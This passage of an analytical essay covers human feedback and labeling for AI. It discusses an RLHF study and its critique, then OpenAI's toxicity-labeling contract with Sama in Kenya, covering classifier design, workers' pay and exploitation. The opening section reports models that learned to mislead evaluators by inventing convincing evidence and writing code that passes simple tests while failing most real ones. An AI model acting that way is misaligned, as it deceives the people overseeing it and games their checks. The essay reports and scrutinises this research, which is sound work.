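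| Source of the reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three. Training mainly made the evaluators more likely to believe the model was right. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become lazier. The reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

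In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct outputs instead. The models were correct more often, and the evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than they had from models trained on the imperfect rewards.

Other researchers later found serious problems in the experiment's code. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The model being trained was given so little of the passage that it could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions, and could only guess and argue persuasively for its guess.

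Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with the general type of reward model, but supplied the full passage, used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they hid most of the passage again but kept the other changes, correctness stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people evaluating a model also lack the time to check everything. That is a reasonable defense of withholding the passage from the reward model, but a weaker one of withholding it from the model that has to answer.

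The original experiment still shows that careful people accepted many more wrong answers from these particular models after training, but it no longer gives a good estimate of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critics' evidence is also partial. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not ask people to evaluate the new model. For programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model.

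### Why flawed labels still produced large gains

Training on lay labelers' choices led to InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3, which seems hard to explain if those choices were badly flawed. Part of the explanation is that careless errors mostly cancel out. GPT-3's most common faults were also easy to see. Labelers needed no special knowledge to notice that a model had ignored the question, or to check a summary against its source text.

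But labelers also measured the improvement, so a habit such as trusting confident answers too readily could have affected both the training and the evaluation. The 85% figure shows that people liked InstructGPT's answers better, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to accuracy and how much to presentation.

The repeated reading experiment avoided this problem because it had an answer key. Its rise from 49% to 72% is good evidence that a reward model based on ordinary people's preferences can make a model more accurate, if the reward model has the information it needs to judge an answer. But most adults could answer those reading questions with enough time. Most lay labelers could not answer a question about a drug interaction or a mathematical proof even with a whole afternoon, so their choices may give a reward model very little information about which answer is correct.

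## Toxicity labeling in Kenya for OpenAI

From November 2021 to March 2022, several dozen employees of the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi labeled passages of text, including descriptions of rape and suicide, to train a toxicity classifier for OpenAI. Recognizing such descriptions takes no expert knowledge. The most detailed account of the work is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which is based on hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers, who stayed anonymous to protect their livelihoods.

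Later reports named some of the workers, but most of the reports relied on the same few people. Mophat Okinyi, Richard Mathenge and Alex Kairu, who joined a July 2023 petition to Kenya's parliament about the work, each appear in at least two of them. Several articles that make the same point may therefore rest on one person's memory.

### Three contracts and three teams

OpenAI had a commercial reason for wanting a filter. In *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, a Scientific American interview about her 2025 book on the company, the journalist Karen Hao said that OpenAI was trying to sell its models more widely and feared a public relations crisis if they produced hateful text for millions of users. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to the book, adds that GPT-3 had already produced sexual material about children when a startup used the model.

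In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama, which is based in San Francisco and employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India, set up one team for each subject. Perrigo put the workforce at around three dozen. *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast based on Hao's reporting, put it at about 50, and Rowe's Guardian article *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (2023) put it at 51. The higher figures may include supervisors, or people who joined late or left early.

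Some workers came from much milder projects. According to TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Mathenge had been marking people and vehicles in laser scans for self-driving cars before Sama put him in charge of a team that labeled explicit text. The workers interviewed by The Wall Street Journal did not know at first that the client was OpenAI or where the passages came from.

Some passages came from the internet and others from language models, according to an OpenAI research paper cited by The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI's researchers reviewed the texts before sending them to Sama. Hao told Scientific American that OpenAI prompted its own models to imagine the worst content on the internet so that the labelers would see a wider range of examples.

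In a 2022 paper on OpenAI's toxicity classifier, Markov and colleagues describe using GPT-3 to generate examples of self-harm text, which were scarce in public datasets. They wrote a prompt template and filled its blanks at random. One version asked for an online forum post in which a friend described a teenage girl who had hurt herself the week before. The post had to be average writing with some errors and include the word "camera". A labeler who received the result would have had little chance of knowing that GPT-3 had made it up.

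### How a labeled passage trains a classifier

Markov and colleagues divided three of their five categories by severity. Self-harm and harassment had no subdivisions.

| Category | Undesired | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | S3: involves minors; S2: depicts acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: other erotic content | S0: not erotic, or in a context such as sex education |
| Hate | H2: threatens or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | H0: neutral mention of a group, or hate speech quoted for comment |
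| Violence | V2: extremely graphic; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depiction in context |

The acceptable classes matter because a classifier trained only on harmful examples could learn to flag any text that mentions sex, violence or an ethnic group. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers partly corrected this by adding pairs of similar sentences, in which one insulted a group of people and the other said the same thing about an object such as a blanket.

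For each passage, the classifier produces eight probabilities, one for each of the five main categories and one each for S3, H2 and V2. Suppose a labeler marks a passage S3. The training data then records a "yes" for sexual content and for S3 and, if nothing else applies, a "no" for the other six. The usual formula for the error in one category is

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

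Here *y* is 1 if the labeler said yes and 0 if the labeler said no, and *p* is the classifier's probability. If the classifier gave this passage a 20% chance of being sexual, the loss is 1.61. At 90%, the loss would be 0.11. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss. If the labeler had clicked "no" by mistake, a 90% prediction would produce a loss of 2.30, and training would push the probability down. Once the classifier is trained, the developer chooses the probability at which the filter starts blocking text.

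Human labels on realistic text greatly improved a classifier for harmful content. Markov and colleagues first trained it on about 90,000 examples from public sources and 69,000 synthetic ones, then added 60,000 labeled passages from actual use of OpenAI's models. They scored each version from 0 to 1 on how well it found harmful passages without flagging harmless ones. The score rose from 0.55 to 0.84 for hate, from 0.09 to 0.62 for self-harm, and from 0.09 to 0.44 for extremely graphic violence.

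The researchers also tried to do without human labelers. They generated twice as much synthetic text as they had labeled data and assumed that each text matched its prompt, so anything generated from a request for hateful content counted as hateful. Adding this text made the classifier worse. At the time, OpenAI still needed people to read and label the disturbing passages its models wrote.

### What OpenAI used the labels for

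The documented uses of the labels are the two that OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo, ChatGPT's filter and the cleaning of training data.

Sama's labels may also have trained the classifier in Markov and colleagues' paper, but this is unconfirmed. The paper mentions "external annotators" without naming Sama. Its four levels of sexual content closely resemble the labels Mathenge described to TheWrap, which included child sexual abuse material, illegal, erotic and nonsexual. The paper also fits The Wall Street Journal's description of research that mixed internet text with machine-written examples. But OpenAI may have used the same categories with several suppliers and for more than one model.

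It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT's filter depended on the work in Nairobi. In CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), an interview published seven months after the investigation, Perrigo said that Sama was the only outsourcing firm known to have done this work for ChatGPT. OpenAI does not disclose its suppliers, so there may have been others.

TheWrap and other outlets confused the work with RLHF. OpenAI added to the confusion in a statement, quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, that called data annotation one of several ways the company collected "human feedback" to guide its models toward safer behavior. In the Scientific American interview, Hao distinguished the Kenyan filter workers from the people who teach a model what a good answer looks like, describing them as different parts of the labor supply chain.

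The filter worked best in English. Hao pointed out to The Wall Street Journal that Kairu would get less protection from it in Swahili. This is consistent with Markov and colleagues' figures for their own classifier. Only about 5% of its training examples were in other languages, and they had not rigorously tested it on those languages. They also based their definition of S2, the category for sexual acts that could be illegal, mainly on US law.

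### A passage with ambiguous consent

In early March 2022, a Sama employee was reading an erotic story that begins with a rape and in which the victim later appears to respond willingly. The employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label the passage as sexual violence. Perrigo saw the question in a project document but found no answer there, and OpenAI declined to comment.

Markov and colleagues' published definitions would not fully settle the question either. The opening scene depicts an act that would be illegal in real life, which suggests S2. But the definitions include no rule on whether to judge a passage by its worst part or as a whole, and a labeler who judged it as a whole might choose S1. The passage also may not belong under violence, since that category covers physical violence and its definition has no reference to coercion.

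The answer affects many more texts than one story. Suppose labelers receive a hundred similar passages and, without a rule, mark 60 as sexual violence and 40 as ordinary erotica. If the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, it minimizes its average loss by giving each passage a 60% probability of being sexual violence. The developer's threshold would then determine whether the filter blocks such texts. If the labelers had all followed the same rule, the classifier could have learned to give a confident answer, though the rule might still be a bad one.

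Markov and colleagues settled such questions in their regular sessions on borderline passages, and also reviewed cases where annotators disagreed with OpenAI's own auditors. InstructGPT's contractors could ask similar questions in a chat room. The Sama employee could also ask OpenAI's researchers, but by early March Sama had already told its staff that the project was ending, which may be why no reply appears.

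The auditors also needed a measure of quality suited to rare material. In one random sample, only 0.09% of passages contained self-harm, so an annotator who never marked any would have been right 99.91% of the time. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten passages that annotators had labeled as undesired and ten that the classifier considered more likely than not to be undesired. They then calculated

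$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is the share of the annotators' positive labels that the auditors confirmed, and *R* is the share of the truly undesired passages that the annotators caught. If auditors confirmed 80% of the annotators' positive labels but the annotators caught only half of the undesired passages, the score would be 0.62. An annotator who marked nothing would catch none of the undesired passages and fail the audit.

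Markov and colleagues looked for remaining mistakes by training two classifiers, each on half the data, and using each to check the other half. They audited a sample of the passages where a classifier disagreed with the human label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabeled, annotators labeled all the disputed passages again. This improved the data but required people to read some passages a second time.

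### How long workers had for each passage

Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. A Sama spokesperson said the number was 70. The two sides also gave different figures for take-home pay.

| | Perrigo's investigation | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Average time per passage | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
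| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |

The times in the table are 540 minutes divided by the number of passages, so they are upper limits. If workers spent an hour of the shift on breaks, the averages would fall to between 1.9 and 3.2 minutes by the workers' figures and 6.9 minutes by Sama's.

Perrigo reported that passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 240 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, a worker with a quota of 250 passages could read an average of about 520 words per passage, with no time left to choose a label. The workers' figures are therefore possible only if most passages were fairly short or workers skimmed the long ones. With 70 passages, a worker could read even the longer ones in full and still have some time to think.

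The Wall Street Journal reported that the passages were at most two sentences long at first and as long as five or six paragraphs later, and that workers might read hundreds a day. Okinyi told Rowe that he read up to 700 a day, an average of 46 seconds each, which would be feasible with two-sentence passages but not with long ones. He was also a quality analyst who checked other people's labels, which may go faster than labeling. The workers and Sama could both be giving honest figures for different months or different jobs. However, Sama did not give a date for the figure of 70 in its statement to Perrigo, and presented it as a correction of the workers' numbers.

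OpenAI's payments allow a rough check on how many passages workers labeled per shift. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour and said the contracts came to about $150,000 in the end, which would cover 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages per shift, workers would have labeled about 93,000 passages. At 150 to 250 per shift, they would have labeled 200,000 to 333,000. Perrigo wrote that OpenAI sent Sama "tens of thousands" of text snippets, which fits Sama's figure better.

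The check relies on doubtful assumptions. Several people may have labeled the same passage, which would make the number of labels much larger than the number of texts. Also, 1,330 shifts divided among three dozen workers is only about 37 each. That is less than two months of full-time work, but the project lasted at least four months. Either the teams were not at full strength for most of that time or Sama did not bill OpenAI for every hour they worked. If the unbilled hours included labeling, the totals above are too low.

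OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets, but Sama set its own and paid labelers commission for meeting goals such as accuracy and speed.

### What OpenAI paid and what workers received

Most members of the three teams were agents, the most junior labelers. According to three employees, agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month and a bonus of about $70 for working with explicit material. Perrigo calculated that they took home at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets. A quality analyst who met every target could earn up to $2 an hour.

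These figures are roughly consistent. Salary and bonus add up to $240 a month, or $1.33 an hour over 20 nine-hour shifts. That leaves almost nothing for tax, so the after-tax minimum of $1.32 is presumably based on fewer hours or includes some commission.

Sama's range of $1.46 to $3.74 is harder to reproduce. BigDATAwire, a trade publication, quoted a separate Sama statement that put monthly pay at 26,600 to 40,000 shillings, or $210 to $323. Over 20 shifts of nine hours each, that is $1.17 to $1.79 an hour, below Sama's hourly range at both ends. Adding the $70 bonus would raise the range to between $1.56 and $2.18. An hourly rate of $3.74 would require about $670 a month. The spokesperson declined to tell Perrigo which jobs paid near the top of the hourly range.

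The two companies' critics and defenders nearly agree on the minimum pay for agents, the junior labelers. Sama's figure is only 14 cents above Perrigo's. They disagree mainly about how much more anyone could earn. Perrigo's figures for agents deserve more weight because he had seen payslips and explained how the pay was made up.

Many later reports use the higher range, but they don't independently confirm it. Rowe attributed $1.46 to $3.74 to a Sama spokesperson, and according to SuperSummary, *Empire of AI* gives the same numbers. The Wall Street Journal's range of $1.50 to $3.75 looks like a rounded version. Mathenge gave TheWrap a lower estimate, saying that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour and sometimes less. The difference may reflect another way of counting hours.

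OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Perrigo calculated was roughly six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't known the workers were getting only a small fraction of the fee, and told TheWrap that it had believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour.

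### The image pilot

In February 2022, Sama began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Perrigo found a billing document for a sample of 1,400 images. OpenAI paid $787.50 for the sample, or about 56 cents per image. The document listed some of the images under C4, OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Others were in C3, which included rape and sexual slavery, or V3, which covered graphic death and injury.

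Sama said that the original agreement did not mention illegal content. After the work started, OpenAI sent "additional instructions" that referred to "some illegal categories", and employees in East Africa immediately raised concerns. According to Sama, it then ended the pilot and gave notice that it would cancel its other work for OpenAI. It also dismissed the staff who had accepted the request without proper checks.

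OpenAI called the problem a miscommunication. It said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 images, did not need them for its filters, and had told Sama so as soon as it learned of the attempt. OpenAI first confirmed to Perrigo that the 1,400 images included C4 material. It later said it had not opened the images and could not confirm this. Both statements could be true if the first relied on Sama's labels, but OpenAI didn't explain the difference.

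The companies agree that Sama tried to collect C4 images and that OpenAI received the batch. They disagree about whether OpenAI requested illegal material in its instructions. OpenAI's denial covers only C4, so it does not fully answer Sama's complaint, which referred to illegal "categories" in the plural. The instructions would probably settle this, but the billing document Perrigo cites shows only what Sama delivered.

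OpenAI didn't specify what it wanted the images for, and Perrigo concluded that the work appeared unrelated to ChatGPT. The images may have been for OpenAI's image generator. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes classifiers that removed violent and sexual pictures from the generator's training data. To build them, OpenAI began with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. A batch of 1,400 images in several categories would suit that purpose, and OpenAI's denial also referred to "pretraining filters". However, OpenAI wrote that it trained those classifiers in-house, and the page doesn't mention Sama.

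In their petition, the workers also said that labelers reviewed some images as well as text, according to Rowe. This could refer to the pilot, although Perrigo describes that task mainly as collecting images. Sama called it an "image classification pilot", so some employees may have had to view and sort the images.

### Why the contracts ended early

The contracts were due to run for about a year, but Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, eight months early. By then OpenAI had spent about three quarters of the planned $200,000, so the work had gone considerably faster than if it had been spread evenly over the year.

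Sama and its managers gave different reasons for leaving. In its statement to Perrigo, the company blamed the request for illegal images. A Sama spokeswoman was vaguer with The Wall Street Journal, citing a dispute with OpenAI over a related project. At a meeting in late February, human resources staff told workers that Sama no longer wanted to expose its employees to such dangerous content. All four of Perrigo's sources said managers had also told them the decision was a response to bad publicity. On February 14, TIME had published Perrigo's earlier investigation into Sama's content moderation for Facebook, where employees watched videos of killings and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour.

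In August 2023, Sama gave Rowe another reason, saying it had dropped the OpenAI contract to focus on its main business of labeling data for computer vision (software that interprets images).

The timing supports the workers' account of bad publicity. On February 17, three days after the Facebook investigation appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior executives that "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Other messages from the period show executives trying to contain the damage. A Lufthansa subsidiary, for example, wanted evidence of its business with Sama removed from Sama's website. But the image pilot was also under way that month, and Perrigo doesn't say when employees objected to it. If they did so before February 17, Gonzalez's message would fit either explanation. Both could well be true, since a company already under scrutiny for exposing workers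 to child abuse videos would have had a strong reason to drop a client whose latest order included illegal images.

The other two explanations, that Sama wanted to protect employees from disturbing content or to specialize in computer vision, are weaker because either should have applied to its Facebook contract too. Sama kept moderating videos of killings and abuse for Facebook after it left the OpenAI project, and did not announce the end of that work until January 2023. The Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million, about twenty times as much as OpenAI's, which may be why Sama took longer to give it up.

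OpenAI told TheWrap that it had asked Sama for more information about working conditions and that Sama then said it was leaving content moderation. TheWrap gives no date for this exchange, which may have taken place around the time of Sama's general withdrawal in 2023. If so, it would not explain what happened a year earlier.

Most of the labelers moved to other projects at Sama without the $70 monthly bonus, and others lost their jobs. Sama told Rowe that it had given full notice and offered employees the chance to join another project. Kairu confirmed receiving an offer to label images of cars. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*, Sama suddenly laid off Okinyi in March 2022, but The Wall Street Journal reported that he and Kairu moved to other work at the company and left at the end of that year. The Journal's version is probably more reliable because it relies on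 Hao's own interviews rather than a summary of the book.

Some workers did not want the project to end, despite what they had to read. One told Perrigo how they answered the human resources staff at the February meeting: "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

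## Was the pay exploitative?

The workers who wanted to keep the OpenAI project took home at most $2 an hour. Perrigo wrote that AI often relies on hidden labor in poorer countries, and that this labor can be "damaging and exploitative". A job can exploit people who want to keep it under some definitions of exploitation but not others.

Most philosophers define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). Low pay alone doesn't meet that definition, since two very poor people can trade on terms that leave both poor without either exploiting the other. Exploitation also doesn't require coercion or harm. *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski, 2007) discusses a case in which a ship in distress asked a tug for help, and the tug's master demanded £1,000 for a rope. The ship's master agreed, and the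 deal left the owner much better off than no rescue would have. A court still found the bargain unjust and returned £800.

Applied to Nairobi, the charge of exploitation makes four claims:

- The work was burdensome.
- The workers received a small share of what it was worth to the client.
- They had few alternatives, so they could not bargain for more.
- Profiting from people in that position is wrong even if they gain from the deal.

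Critics can accuse Sama, which set the wages, or OpenAI, which bought the labor, and the evidence differs for each.

### The wage against local benchmarks

Sama itself treated the work as burdensome, since it paid its junior labelers, called agents, a bonus of about $70 for explicit material on top of their $170 monthly salary.

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so Perrigo compared the workers' pay with the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time, $1.52 an hour. Agents took home between 5% and 13% less than that. The bottom of the range that Sama gave, $1.46, was also slightly below the receptionist minimum, while a quality analyst who met every target could earn about a third more than the minimum. Tax may explain some of the gap, because minimum wages normally apply to pay before tax and Perrigo's figures are after tax.

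However, a receptionist doesn't spend the day reading descriptions of rape. If the $70 bonus was ordinary pay, agents earned slightly less than a receptionist and got nothing extra for reading this material. If it was compensation for the material, an agent who worked 20 nine-hour shifts a month earned about 94 cents an hour before tax for the rest of the job, 38% below the receptionist's minimum.

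The pay looks much better against a different benchmark. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) called Sama's wages generous in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. They put average entry-level pay at $301 a month including benefits, about two and a half times Kenya's "formal minimum wage". That implies a minimum of roughly $120 a month, and an agent on the OpenAI project earned twice that minimum in salary and bonus. Atkin and colleagues were presumably using the minimum for less skilled work. If so, both comparisons can be correct, and the pay was good for an unskilled job but poor for an office job.

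A living wage covers a decent basic standard of living, and the legal minimum wage may be lower. The main outside evidence on whether Sama paid a living wage comes from Fairwork, a research project at Oxford that scores companies' working conditions out of ten. Sama earned no points when Fairwork first assessed it in 2023. It then made 24 changes, which included guaranteeing a living wage and ending unpaid overtime, according to Fairwork (2023). Its score rose to five, including both of Fairwork's points for pay, one for paying the local minimum wage and one for paying the local living wage.

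The initial zero doesn't prove that Sama had paid less than a living wage, because Fairwork gives a point only for verifiable evidence. But Sama introduced the guarantee more than a year after the OpenAI project ended, so the guarantee cannot have protected that project's workers. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) interviewed workers at three of Sama's centers in Kenya and Uganda and reported "alarming accounts of low wages" and insecure work in *The poverty of ethical AI*.

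Sama lost the living-wage point. Fairwork (2025) lowered its score to three and gave it only the point for the minimum wage, and the follow-up Fairwork report listed the living wage among the remaining gaps. Four months later, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees after Facebook parent Meta ends Nairobi office* (Kimani, 2026) quotes the company's announcement: "Our teams receive living wages and full benefits". The published statement contains no wage figures, so it doesn't refute Fairwork's finding, and it describes the workforce of 2026, so it has little bearing on what Sama paid in 2021.

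### From $12.50 an hour to $2 or less

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between 11% and 16% of that. Sama replied that the rate had to cover all its costs.

The reply is partly persuasive, because no outsourcing firm can pass on everything a client pays. The hourly comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because Sama may not have billed OpenAI for every hour its staff worked. If Sama employed three dozen people on the project for four months at $240 a month each, their salaries and bonuses came to about $35,000, or 23% of the $150,000 that OpenAI paid in total. If it employed 51 people for five months, the total was about $61,000, or 41%. Both figures are rough, since some people earned more than an agent and the teams may not always have been fully staffed.

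But Sama listed its costs without saying how large they were, and the fairness of the wage depends heavily on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an employer who gains $10 from an hour's labor and pays $3 to a worker who needs $2 to subsist. The job creates $8 of benefit for the two of them together, and the worker gets $1 of it. In general,

$$\text{worker's share} = \frac{w - r}{v - r}$$

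Here *w* is the wage, *r* is the least the worker would accept, and *v* is what the hour is worth to the employer. For an agent on the OpenAI project, *w* was about $1.33 before tax. A reasonable estimate of *r* is 94 cents, the agent's pay without the bonus, because most labelers later moved to other Sama projects that didn't pay the bonus. For Sama, *v* was $12.50 minus its costs other than the wage. If those costs came to $6.25 an hour, the agent received about 7% of the benefit, and if they came to $11, about 70%. Either share would be smaller after accounting for how unpleasant the reading was, and an agent who would have paid 39 cents an hour to avoid the reading gained nothing.

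The published figures don't show whether Sama kept an unfair share. Even with full accounts, knowing how the benefits were divided would not fully settle whether the pay was exploitative. Suppose a hiker dying of thirst pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker gets nearly all the benefit, since survival is worth far more than $1,000, yet the seller seems to be exploiting the hiker.

The case against OpenAI depends less on Sama's accounts. By the estimates above, doubling every salary and bonus would have cost between $35,000 and $61,000. In January 2023, ten months after the labeling ended, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. That valuation reflected much more than a toxicity filter, but the company could clearly have afforded to pay more.

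It would also have had to pay more elsewhere. Anthropic paid Upwork workers at least $20 an hour to review harmful conversations, about fifteen times an agent's minimum take-home pay. Those workers lived in the United States, and critics and defenders disagree about whether American pay is the right comparison. The philosopher John Locke held that a just price is the market price where the sale takes place, so a merchant may charge more for corn in a famine-struck port than in a well-supplied one. By that standard, the agents' pay should be compared with market wages in Nairobi.

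OpenAI said it had not known that the workers received so little of the fee. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that exploiters must believe, or ought to have believed, that their gain wrongs the other party. On this view, OpenAI's ignorance would excuse it only if it had no reason to ask what the labelers earned. It did have reason, because it was buying distressing work in a low-wage country from a firm with its own costs to cover.

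### The randomized trial of jobs at Sama

Sama markets itself as an ethical AI company and claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Sama says that by 2016 it wanted outside researchers to validate the benefits it had been measuring itself. The resulting trial, by Atkin and colleagues at MIT, is the best evidence in the company's defense.

The researchers took 1,115 eligible applicants to Sama's free training course, which was aimed at low-income people in Nairobi aged 18 to 35, and assigned them at random to three groups:

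| Group | People | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 281 | No place on the course |
| Training only | 286 | A ten-day course in digital work |
| Training and job referral | 548 | The course and a chance to apply for a job at Sama |

Interviewers telephoned the participants about 16 months and again about two and a half years after they joined. By the second survey, the control group earned an average of 13,440 shillings a month, and the referral group earned 4,973 more, a gain of 37%. Allowing for chance, the true gain was probably between 15% and 59%. The estimated gain was larger for women (60%) than for men (26%). The referral group's unemployment rate was also about 10 percentage points lower, and its members rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

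These averages understate the gain for people who got jobs at Sama, because only about half the referral group ever worked there. If the whole gain went to them, each earned about 10,000 shillings more a month. But much of the gain came from working more. The referral group worked 22% more hours than the control group, so its hourly earnings were only about 12% higher.

The course did little without the job. At the first survey, the training-only group was doing somewhat worse than the control group, possibly because its members were holding out for technical jobs they could not get. By the second survey, its members earned 15% more on average than the control group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

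Only about 61% of the trial's referral group responded to the first survey, compared with 91% of the control group, though response rates were nearly equal at the second. The surveys ended in 2020, more than a year before the OpenAI project began. At the time of the surveys, Sama's staff were doing jobs such as tagging images for clients like Google and Walmart, so the rise in life satisfaction is not evidence about people who read descriptions of child abuse.

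The control group is a useful local comparison for the OpenAI project. An agent's salary and bonus came to about 29,600 shillings a month, more than twice the control group's average, but that average includes people without work. Those with jobs earned about 19,000 shillings, so the agents earned roughly 50% more. However, the agents worked longer hours, and prices had risen in the year or two since the control group's earnings were recorded.

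The trial therefore makes it hard to argue that Sama's ordinary jobs left people worse off. It also supports the claim that workers had few alternatives, since 30 percent of the control group was unemployed and the group as a whole averaged 27 hours of work a week. People in that position can't easily turn down an offer or hold out for a better one.

It is unclear whether experience at Sama improved workers' options. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* describes Edwin, a Kenyan data worker who has found that other employers don't value his skills in tagging photos and prompting chatbots. In the trial, however, members of the referral group who had worked at Sama and left earned about 8,300 shillings a month more than those Sama never hired. This may be because Sama hired people who would have done well anywhere.

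Philosophers disagree about whether it matters why good jobs are scarce. Hillel Steiner argues that a low wage is exploitative if an earlier injustice deprived the workers of better options, but not if their skills are merely common. Robert Goodin argues that it is wrong to press an advantage over vulnerable people, whatever made them vulnerable. On Goodin's view, a critic can fault an employer simply for using unemployment to keep wages down, while on Steiner's the critic must also show how an injustice caused the unemployment.

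### What the workers' choice shows

Zwolinski defends low-paid factory jobs by pointing out that workers choose them. The choice is strong evidence that the job is their best option, even if all their options are poor. Taking the job away will therefore probably harm them, and it also overrides a decision that was theirs to make. Even a choice made under threat deserves some respect. Someone who stopped a mugging victim from handing over a wallet, believing that death is better than dishonor, would wrong the victim. Zwolinski concludes that outsiders should not remove such jobs by banning or boycotting them, but the argument does not show that the employer is behaving well.

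The end of the OpenAI project, which managers blamed on bad publicity, resembles the outcome Zwolinski warns about. The workers answered that the job was how they provided for their families. An agent who moved to another project lost the bonus, which had made up 29% of salary and bonus combined. Some of the others lost their jobs.

The answer deserves weight because it came from people who had done the work for months, although only one worker's account of the meeting is public. It shows that they preferred the project to anything Sama was likely to offer in its place. It is weaker evidence that the pay was fair, since the shipowner would also have objected if the tug had sailed away, even though the price of the rope was unjust.

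If publicity causes a client or supplier to withdraw, workers can end up worse off than they were while exploited, so critics who care about the workers have reason to demand better terms instead of an end to the contract.

### Can a deal be wrong if both sides gain?

The best philosophical defense of OpenAI and Sama is that they did more for the workers than companies that never hired in Nairobi. A developer that bought all its labels in California would have done nothing for Kenyans, and nobody would have accused it of exploiting them. It seems odd to blame OpenAI, which helped a little, more than a developer that didn't help at all.

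Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped much of the later debate, made this puzzle precise with what philosophers call the nonworseness claim. The claim is that dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than leaving them alone if the deal benefits them, they consent to it, and it has no bad effects on others. Zwolinski illustrates it with Nike's factory in Serang, Indonesia, where workers earned 5,200 rupiahs a day in 1996, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Critics blamed Nike for paying its workers too little, but most people did not blame it for doing nothing for the farm workers, who were much poorer.

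Most theorists of exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt the claim that exploiting poor people is no worse than ignoring them. If the claim is true, ignoring them may be worse than people suppose, which would count against the companies that stay away.

A critic who rejects the nonworseness claim has to explain why hiring someone creates a duty to treat them better than a stranger. Ruth Sample argues that exploitation degrades people in a way that neglect does not. Zwolinski replies that using people's labor with their free consent does not degrade them. Faraci's *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* begins with an employee whose full-time wage doesn't cover food and shelter. The employer could easily pay more and still make a profit, and the employee accepts because every alternative is worse. The wage seems wrong, but defenders of the nonworseness claim want to know why it is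 wrong.

Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that wages are the workers' share of something they helped to make, so they can be unfairly low even if the employer had no duty to hire anyone. If you bake a cake alone, you can offer your neighbor as small a slice as you like. But if you have the oven and ingredients and ask your neighbor to bake because you don't know how, the cake belongs to both of you. You can't decide alone how much your neighbor gets, even though you were free to ask someone else. Kates argues that defenders of the nonworseness claim treat wages as a gift from the employer, like a slice of the cake you baked alone.

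The labels from Nairobi were a joint product in this sense. OpenAI supplied the passages, Sama the office and managers, and the employees the judgments, for which OpenAI's researchers had found no good substitute. If Kates is right, the workers had a claim to some share, and their acceptance of the wage does not settle whether it was fair. But his argument does not determine the size of that share, and it is much harder to work out what three parties owe one another than what two bakers owe each other. Someone could accept his argument and still think that 23% of the fee was enough.

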